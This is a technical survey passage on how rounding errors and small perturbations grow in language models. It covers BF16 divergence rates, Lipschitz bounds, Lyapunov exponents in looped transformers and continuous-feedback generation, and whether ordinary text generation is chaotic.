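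In ordinary text generation, one changed token can alter everything after it, because each token becomes part of the model's next input. That input then differs by a whole token, so the perturbation is no longer small. Yuan and colleagues measured how often outputs diverge by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, gave diverging outputs on over 90 per cent of the 500 MATH500 problems in BF16 and on 2.2 per cent in FP32.

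A problem counts as diverging if any of its 12 outputs differs from the rest, so the rate for a single pair of runs would be lower. The contrast between the formats is still strong evidence that rounding causes the differences. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

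One of the paper's examples shows how coarse BF16 is. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. The two words' scores therefore differed by 0.125 in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one score could account for the change.

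Du, Khan and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the task. The 100 per cent figure comes from versions of Qwen with unusually severe precision problems. For TinyLlama, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems.

They then traced rounding errors through TinyLlama's 22 layers. The error in the last layer was no larger where outputs diverged (1.02) than where they agreed (1.14), so the size of the error alone did not predict which outputs would diverge. The margin between the top two tokens averaged 0.039 where outputs diverged and 5.733 where they agreed. This contrast is less informative than the finding about the error, because part of it follows from the selection. They measured the diverging outputs at the step where the token changed, and a token can change only if the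 margin is small compared with the error.

The last matrix multiplication, which turns the hidden state into token scores, contributed much of the error that made outputs differ. Repeating only this multiplication in FP32, and only when the margin was below 0.001, raised the share of identical outputs from 41 to 63 per cent. Using FP32 for more of the network's final operations lowered the share to 44 per cent. Increasing precision in part of a program doesn't necessarily bring two runs closer, because it also changes results at steps where the runs already agreed.

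Runs that produce different text may still give equivalent results. Two runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced identical text for 26.2 per cent of a set of programming problems, but their code had the same test outcome for 97.6 per cent. On mathematics problems, however, 19 per cent of the model's answers changed between right and wrong, although accuracy moved only from 27 to 28 per cent.

To measure the slope of the map from states to scores, which these divergence rates do not measure, the engineer has to keep the tokens fixed, as in step 3 of the procedure. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, use such a replay to study looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They first let each model generate its answers. They then run it again on the prompts with those answers held fixed, and record the hidden states after every loop. Any two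 states recorded for a given token are directly comparable because the text is the same.

Their results also show that the size of a state difference doesn't determine its effect. In one model, the states after 4 loops differed from those after 32 by at most 18 per cent of their length for 90 per cent of the prompt tokens, and by at most 20 per cent for 90 per cent of the answer tokens. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 48.3 per cent when the model used only 4 loops for every prompt token except the last. It fell to 42.5 per cent when the model also used 4 loops for the answer.

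### Predicting rounding error from a perturbation

Perturbing an input can also help predict how large the rounding error should be. TTrace (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a debugging tool that uses this idea to find mistakes in software that trains a model on many GPUs. Such software adds numbers in a different order from a program on a single GPU, so the two give different results even when both are correct. To detect a mistake, the developer needs to know how large a difference is normal.

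TTrace runs a trusted single-GPU program twice, once on the original input and once on the input with a random perturbation about as large as one rounding error. At each layer, it divides the norm of the difference between the two runs by the norm of the activations, and uses the result to estimate normal rounding error. If the multi-GPU program differs from the trusted one by much more than this estimate, it probably contains a bug.

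In BF16 tests with up to 128 layers, the relative differences grew gradually and stayed within a small multiple of BF16's relative rounding error. A correct multi-GPU program differed from the trusted one by a similar amount, while the mistakes examined produced differences about 100 times the relative rounding error. TTrace detected 11 known mistakes and 3 new ones in widely used training software.

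Jiang and colleagues call the layers smooth on this evidence. That can be consistent with ratios in the millions because the two studies divide by perturbations of very different sizes. BF16's relative rounding error is about 0.004. If a perturbation of that size changes the output by 0.02, the ratio is 5. Dividing the same output change by a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 200 million. TTrace's perturbations are about as large as the rounding errors, so the rounding term η/ε stays moderate.

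TTrace's perturbations point in random directions, while Islam and colleagues stepped along a sensitive one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction, so a stretching factor of 615 contributes only about 10 to the ratio. TTrace also combines all the entries of a layer's output into one number, which can hide a steep response at a single token.

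TTrace's success is therefore good evidence about typical rounding errors but weak evidence about the Lipschitz constant. Its theory assumes that each layer is Lipschitz near the state, with a constant close to 1. It makes nearly the same assumption about the program, but that assumption fails for very small perturbations because the program's outputs change in steps. Adding η to the right-hand side of the inequality would fix this at the scale TTrace uses.

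*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) explains how slopes affect the rounding floor. Each layer adds a rounding error, which later layers can magnify. If layer k adds a block's output to its input, and the block's Jacobian has norm ρₖ at the current state, the layer multiplies small errors by at most 1 + ρₖ. To first order, the total error is at most the sum of the layers' own errors, each multiplied by the factors 1 + ρₖ of all later layers. With 11 later layers and ρₖ = 0.5 in each, an error from the first layer could grow by a factor of up to 1.5¹¹, or about 86.

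A network with steep layers can therefore have a high rounding floor, which makes its slope harder to measure. On GPT-2, Baek's estimate of the total error correlated positively with the measured difference from FP32 in all 18 runs. Including the factors for later layers improved the prediction in 17 of those runs. The estimate ranked the layers by their contribution less reliably, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36.

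TTrace provides even weaker evidence about trained models. Jiang and colleagues prove that a freshly initialised transformer layer has a Lipschitz constant close to 1 with high probability, and TTrace checks only one training iteration. Khromov and Singh found that training can make a network much steeper. Islam and colleagues tested fully trained models, and the strongest direction they found for one short prompt had a stretching factor of 615.

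## How perturbations grow over many steps

A Lipschitz constant limits how far apart two states can move in one step. Many systems apply a map repeatedly, using each output as the next input, so small differences can build up. In this section, a state is the vector the map acts on, which may be the activations between two layers, the memory of a looped block, or the vector a model feeds back to itself.

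### The bound after T steps

Suppose a map is L-Lipschitz on some region, and two runs start ε apart and stay inside the region. After one step they are at most εL apart. The second step multiplies that distance by at most L again, so they are then at most εL² apart. After T steps the limit is

ε·Lᵀ.

| L | Lᵀ for T = 100 | Steps before a difference of 10⁻⁶ could reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | never |
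| 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.1 | about 13,800 | 145 |
| 2 | about 10³⁰ | 20 |

Hong's bound for learned dynamics is a sum of terms of this kind, because the model introduces a new error at every step. The bound here covers only a single error at the start.

If L is proven to be below 1, every difference shrinks towards zero over many steps. A measured slope below 1 doesn't guarantee this, since the true constant may be higher. If L is above 1, the bound allows differences to grow exponentially, but they may never do so.

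### Lipschitz and chaotic at once

The logistic map sends x to μx(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is μ(1 − 2x), so its Lipschitz constant on that interval is μ.

With μ = 3.83, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of three values, and a small perturbation dies out. With μ = 3.8, the values never repeat, and a small perturbation grows by a factor of about 1.54 per step on average until it is as large as the range of values allows. A system is chaotic if it stays bounded, doesn't settle into a cycle, and magnifies tiny differences exponentially on average. The map with μ = 3.8 is chaotic even though it has the smaller Lipschitz constant, so even an exact one-step constant isn't enough to determine whether long-run prediction is possible.

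The bound also overestimates growth in the chaotic map. For a starting difference of 10⁻¹⁰, it guarantees only that the difference stays below 1 for 17 steps, but at the average growth rate the difference takes about 54 steps to reach 1. The slope reaches 3.8 only at the ends of the interval. After the first few steps, a run stays between about 0.18 and 0.95, where the slope is at most about 3.4 and falls to zero at 0.5.

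### Measuring the average growth

The Lyapunov exponent measures this average. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, defines the finite-time version over K steps as

Λ = (1/K)·ln ‖J_K ⋯ J₂J₁‖,

where J₁ to J_K are the Jacobians at the states that the run visits. The most sensitive small perturbation then grows by a factor of e^Λ per step on average. For the logistic map with μ = 3.8, the exponent over a long run is about 0.43, and e^0.43 is about 1.54.

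An engineer can estimate the exponent without computing derivatives by running two copies of the system side by side. Jones (2026) generally takes this approach in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*.

1. Run the system for 300 steps and discard them, so that the starting point matters less.
2. Copy the state and move the copy a distance of 10⁻⁶.
3. Apply the map to both states, and record the logarithm of the new distance divided by the old one.
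4. Move the copy back along the line between the two states until it is 10⁻⁶ away again.
5. Repeat the last two steps 300 times and average the logarithms.

If three steps multiply the distance by 2, 0.5 and 3, the logarithms of these factors add up to ln 3, or 1.10, and the exponent is their average, 0.37. Without the rescaling in step 4, the distance would soon reach the size of the region and stop growing, which would pull the average towards zero. Repeated steps also tend to turn the difference towards the direction that grows most in the long run, so the choice of starting direction rarely matters.

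The rounding floor can make an exponent appear positive when it is not. In Jones's simple model, each copy carries rounding noise of relative size s. At a relative offset of ε, the measured exponent is roughly the larger of the true exponent and ln(√2·s/ε). With s = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives about 7.3 even if the map shrinks every perturbation. Testing several offsets can expose a false exponent, because it rises by about 2.3 each time the offset shrinks tenfold, while a real one stays the same. Jones traced false exponents in early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model to one normalization step that the software computed in lower precision.

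In a language model, a step can mean passing through one layer, applying a looped block once, or generating one token. Layers have different weights, and their number is small and fixed. A looped block applies the same map every time. Generating a token runs the whole network and then usually keeps only the chosen token. A growth exponent measured for one of these processes therefore doesn't apply to the others.

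### From layer to layer

Farid measured how training changes the growth of perturbations across the layers of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The state was the full set of activations for 16 tokens. Farid used power iteration to compute each layer's Jacobian norm and averaged the results over eight prompts.

A layer can also change the size of the activations, so Farid subtracted the logarithm of that change to get a relative exponent. This exponent is positive if a perturbation can grow faster than the activations do. The smaller model has 70 million parameters and 6 layers, and the larger one has 160 million parameters and 12 layers.

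| Measurement | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, a typical layer in the 70M model could stretch a perturbation about twice as much as it stretched the activations, and after training about ten times as much. The exponent of the whole stack rose far less. It had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the layers kept getting steeper until the end of training.

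The alignment ratio accounts for the difference. It is the logarithm of the whole stack's Jacobian norm divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' Jacobian norms. It equals 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most. Training made the layers less aligned, as in the diagonal matrices whose product bound was far too large.

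Because of the misalignment, each trained stack stretches the most sensitive perturbation only roughly 1,000-fold. Multiplying the layers' norms at the same states would give about 10⁸ for the 70M model and 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for the 160M model. The product is too large by a factor of at least 100,000, even though it uses the slopes at visited states instead of the largest slopes anywhere.

A 1,000-fold stretch is moderate only by comparison. Some of it may also be growth in the activations, which normalization removes before the model computes token scores. The evidence comes from two small models and short texts, and Farid leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

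*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found a similar combination of steep parts and limited total growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Jacobian norms of the attention and feed-forward blocks were above 1 in every layer, but a small perturbation of one token's vector grew only in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers, and shrank in the last layers.

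In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its initial size. The fitted power was 0.993 ± 0.007, so the difference ratio was nearly constant over the tested scales. At smaller scales, rounding error in the 16-bit format limited the measurement.

### From loop to loop

Looped transformers repeat one block of layers before they produce each token. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) treats these loops as a search for a fixed point, a state that the loop leaves unchanged. If one loop has a Lipschitz constant q below 1, it is a contraction, and after k loops the distance to the fixed point is at most qᵏ times its initial value. With q = 0.9, at most 3.4 per cent of the initial distance is left after 32 loops.

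A contraction has only one fixed point, so a contracting loop that received the input only at the start would converge to the same state for every question. Designers avoid this by feeding the encoded input u into every iteration. In the additive version, each iteration replaces the state x with S(u + x), where S is the trained block.

Pethick argues that feeding in the input also makes the loop contract when the underlying map is mildly expansive. Writing z = (u + x)/2 and T(z) = S(2z) turns the loop into

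z → ½u + ½T(z).

When two states receive the same input, the terms in u cancel and the factor ½ halves the remaining difference. The loop is therefore a contraction whenever T has a Lipschitz constant below 2.

The algebra is right, but T is not the trained block. T doubles its input before applying S, so its Lipschitz constant is twice that of S, and a constant below 2 for T is the same condition as a constant below 1 for S. Adding the same vector u to two states doesn't change the distance between them, so it can't turn an expansive block into a contraction. A model that averaged the input with the output of its trained block, giving each a weight of ½, would contract for any block with a constant below 2.

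Whether a trained loop shrinks perturbations therefore has to be measured. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) compared five model configurations. Only Huginn-0125, a public looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, shrank perturbations. The other four, including two transformers without loops, amplified them at similar rates.

Huginn, which contracts perturbations, was trained with a random number of loops. Dau and colleagues also trained their own looped model this way, but it still amplified perturbations, so varying the number of loops was not enough to produce a contraction in that model.

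Dau and colleagues describe Huginn's loop as a contraction mapping, but measurements at visited states show only that perturbations shrink around those states.

Normalization can make a steep loop contract. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, study a loop that repeats a single self-attention layer:

X → N(X + η(C + A(X))).

X holds the token vectors, C is the input, A is attention, η is the step size, and N rescales each token to length 1 and then applies learned gains. If every token entering N has length at least R and no gain exceeds g, the Jacobian norm of the loop is at most

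(g/R)·(1 + η‖J_A‖),

where J_A is the Jacobian of attention. With g = 1, η = 1 and ‖J_A‖ = 3, the bound is 2 for R = 2 but 0.5 for R = 8. Long vectors shrink more when N rescales them, and so do the differences between them.

Tomihari and Karakida confirmed that normalization lowers the largest Lyapunov exponent in a practical model. Their best-performing models had a largest exponent close to zero, so perturbations grew or shrank slowly. An exponent of 0.01 enlarges a perturbation by 17 per cent over 16 loops, and an exponent of −0.01 shrinks it by 15 per cent, so the sign hardly matters for a short run. The link between a near-zero exponent and good performance is an association, and the exponent might cause the performance or training might produce both.

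### Feeding back a continuous output

Jones studied a form of generation that feeds an average of all the token vectors back into the model instead of choosing a token. At each step, the model takes a fixed prompt followed by one vector and computes the probabilities of the next token. The average, weighted by these probabilities, replaces that vector in the next step. The state is therefore a single vector, which has 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the most closely studied model.

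An average of token vectors stays within the bounded region they span, and the map is smooth on that region and therefore Lipschitz there. Jones nevertheless found chaos. The behaviour depends on the temperature, which divides the token scores before softmax, and on the strength of a fixed steering vector added to the activations halfway through the network. At some settings, the most probable tokens form a loop such as "is it is it". Jones calls a setting chaotic if its exponent exceeds 0.001 and the states don't repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer.

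The Jacobian of the map shows where the temperature enters:

J = (1/T)·Σ·J_N.

T is the temperature, J_N is the Jacobian of the network up to its last hidden state, and Σ is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's probabilities. Σ is large when several tokens with different vectors have substantial probability, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it.

The formula can be used to prove that the map is a contraction at high temperatures. No two token vectors in this model are more than 1.211 apart, so the norm of Σ is at most 1.211²/4, or 0.367. The map therefore contracts whenever T exceeds 0.367 times the largest norm of J_N in the region. Jones calculates from the steepest states visited in the runs that this threshold is at least 2,700 at every steering strength sampled. Without steering, the highest temperature at which Jones found chaos in long sweeps was about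 1.9, so the worst-case proof begins to apply only at temperatures more than 1,000 times higher.

To test what the exponents mean for reproducibility, Jones ran 448 settings twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic. The two runs differed only in how the software grouped the calculations into batches, which changes the rounding. Of the settings, 192 were chaotic, 192 were periodic and 64 had neither label.

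| Result over 1,500 steps | Chaotic settings | Periodic settings |
|---|---|---|
| States more than 1 per cent apart at some point | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Different most probable tokens in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When the matrix shapes stayed the same, the two runs were identical to the last bit in all 448 settings, so rounding caused the differences. The chaotic runs also separated at about the time predicted from their exponents. A rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 per step needs about 107 steps to reach 0.01. Across the chaotic settings, the median ratio of actual to predicted time was 0.91.

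The contrast depends on high precision. In BF16, the runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones. Rounding errors in that format are so large that a contracting loop can't keep two runs close by this measure.

The chaotic label also applies only to the steps that were run, because no finite run can rule out a later cycle. Jones followed 192 settings labeled chaotic from each of two parameter maps for 100,000 steps, more than 100 times longer than the original run. Over those steps, 176 settings from one map and 143 from the other never settled into a cycle. The rest did so after 600 to 97,500 steps.

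### Why one-step norms could not separate the two groups

The Lyapunov exponent can't exceed the average logarithm of the one-step Jacobian norms along a run. Jones calculated this upper bound for chaotic and periodic settings and found it positive in all of them. On one parameter map, the median bound was 2.98 for chaotic settings and 2.57 for periodic ones, while the median exponent for chaotic settings was 0.30. For the chaotic settings, the median bound corresponds to a perturbation growing about 20-fold per step, while the median exponent corresponds to growth of about 1.35-fold.

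Two maps of the plane show how this can happen:

- (a, b) → (10b, 0.01a)
- (a, b) → (10b, 0.2a)

Both maps have a Jacobian norm of 10 at every point because they multiply a change in b by 10. But that change ends up in the first coordinate, which the next step shrinks. Two steps of the upper map multiply every difference by 0.1, and two steps of the lower map multiply every difference by 2. The exponent is therefore −1.15 for the upper map and 0.35 for the lower map, although the one-step bound is ln 10, or 2.30, for both.

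Evaluating the slope only at visited states doesn't remove this error, since the norm still measures stretching in the most stretched direction at each step. An engineer has to measure several steps together. Jones multiplied the Jacobians of k consecutive steps, took the norm of the product, and averaged its logarithm per step. In a sample of 24 settings, the median excess of the bound over the exponent fell as follows.

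| Steps multiplied together | Excess, chaotic settings | Excess, periodic settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 0.036 | 0.12 |

With blocks of up to four steps, the bound had the same sign as the exponent in 13 of the 24 settings, about what chance would give. With blocks of 16 steps, the signs matched in 22. Computing the block norms requires states that a run visited, so this method can't predict chaos from the weights alone.

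### Whether ordinary text generation is chaotic

Ordinary generation keeps only the chosen token at each step. Jaca and colleagues tested how this affects the growth of perturbations in the small reasoning model. They added a tiny random perturbation to the prompt's vectors, had the model pick its top token at every step, and compared the hidden states with those of the original run.

In about 90 per cent of the pairs, both runs at first produced the same text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the states quickly moved far apart. An exponential curve generally fitted the distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete, and propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead. Farid also lists the exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured.

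They interpret the pattern as a perturbation that accumulates until it changes a token. But a transformer limits how much the perturbation can accumulate while both runs generate the same text. The generated tokens enter the network as identical vectors in both runs, so the only difference comes from the prompt. To reach a later state, that difference must pass up through the layers, once each, however many tokens the model has generated.

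This rules out lasting exponential growth before the first token changes. If normalization limits the length of the token vectors, Castin and colleagues' bound for each attention layer grows like √n, where n is the number of tokens. For a network with N layers, the bound grows no faster than a constant times n^(N/2). The logarithm of this bound, divided by n, tends to zero, so no positive exponential growth rate per token can persist. The continuous loop that Jones studied has no such limit, because every step sends the full perturbation through all the layers again.

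The sudden separation may therefore need no growth at all. A perturbation of constant size could simply remain present until the model reaches a near-tie between two tokens. The two explanations predict different waiting times:

- If the perturbation grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, making it ten times smaller delays the first difference by ln 10/0.1, or about 23 tokens.
- If it keeps a constant size and near-ties turn up at random, making it ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer, for example 500 tokens instead of 50.

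An engineer could distinguish them by measuring the waiting time at several perturbation sizes, all of which would have to be well above the rounding floor. Jaca and colleagues used perturbations of length 0.00025 to 0.0005, which is close to the floor they report for the 16-bit format, so rounding may have contributed to some of the changed tokens.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. The runs never diverged when each token attended only to itself. They diverged almost at once with very short windows, never with intermediate windows, and after a delay with long windows. They attribute the intermediate result to identical generated tokens eventually filling the window and pushing the perturbed prompt out. This takes more tokens than one window holds, because stacked layers can relay information past a single window. Only attention moves information between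 positions in a transformer, so it must carry the perturbation forward. The experiment confirms this but doesn't show that the perturbation grows exponentially.

Their remaining evidence for chaos is indirect. They plotted when the hidden state returned close to an earlier value, and found many short stretches in which two parts of a run resembled each other. Chaotic systems produce such patterns, but so would any text that reuses phrases. They also estimated the dimension of the set of states and found it far below the hidden state's 1,536 coordinates. This estimate depends on the choice of distance measure, and they treat it as an indicator of structure, not a precise value.

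A system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, which is one objection to calling text chaotic. The objection holds for the continuous loop in the limit of zero temperature, where the loop feeds back a single token and must repeat within 151,936 steps, the size of the vocabulary. But a model that reads its last 3,096 tokens has about 10^16,042 possible windows, so the guarantee of repetition is irrelevant to any text the model could produce. A computer simulation of the logistic map also has finitely many states, and its exponent is still informative over the range of scales where differences grow steadily.

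A stronger objection is that a Lyapunov exponent describes very small perturbations, which in ordinary generation either leave the text unchanged or change a whole token. The size of that jump doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation. Lowering the temperature T turns a smooth response into a jump. Between two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid of the score difference divided by T, so at T = 0.001 it is as steep as a sigmoid with a gain of 1,000, and at T = 0 it is discontinuous.

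The evidence supports calling the continuous loop chaotic over the number of steps tested. In that loop, the exponents agree with derivatives to within 0.0041 and predict when two runs separate. For ordinary text, the evidence supports only sensitivity to small changes, which jumps in token choice alone can cause.

Answers can remain reliable even when the text leading to them is sensitive to perturbations. Jones tested Soft Thinking, a method that feeds averaged token vectors back while the model reasons, on 256 school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21 per cent of the answers. When both runs received the same recorded vectors, only 6 per cent changed, so much of the difference came through the feedback. When only the most probable token was fed back, 17.6 per cent changed, which was not detectably different from the result for averaged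 vectors. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning using the most probable token, 2.3 per cent changed.

The model solved at most 30 per cent of the problems with Soft Thinking and 89 per cent with ordinary reasoning, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in accuracy. Three models trained for reasoning solved 74 to 90 per cent. Changing the batch size altered 161 of their answers with Soft Thinking and 132 with ordinary sampling. When both runs finished within their length limits, 3 of 480 answers changed with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. All the other changes came from problems on which at least one run reached its limit.
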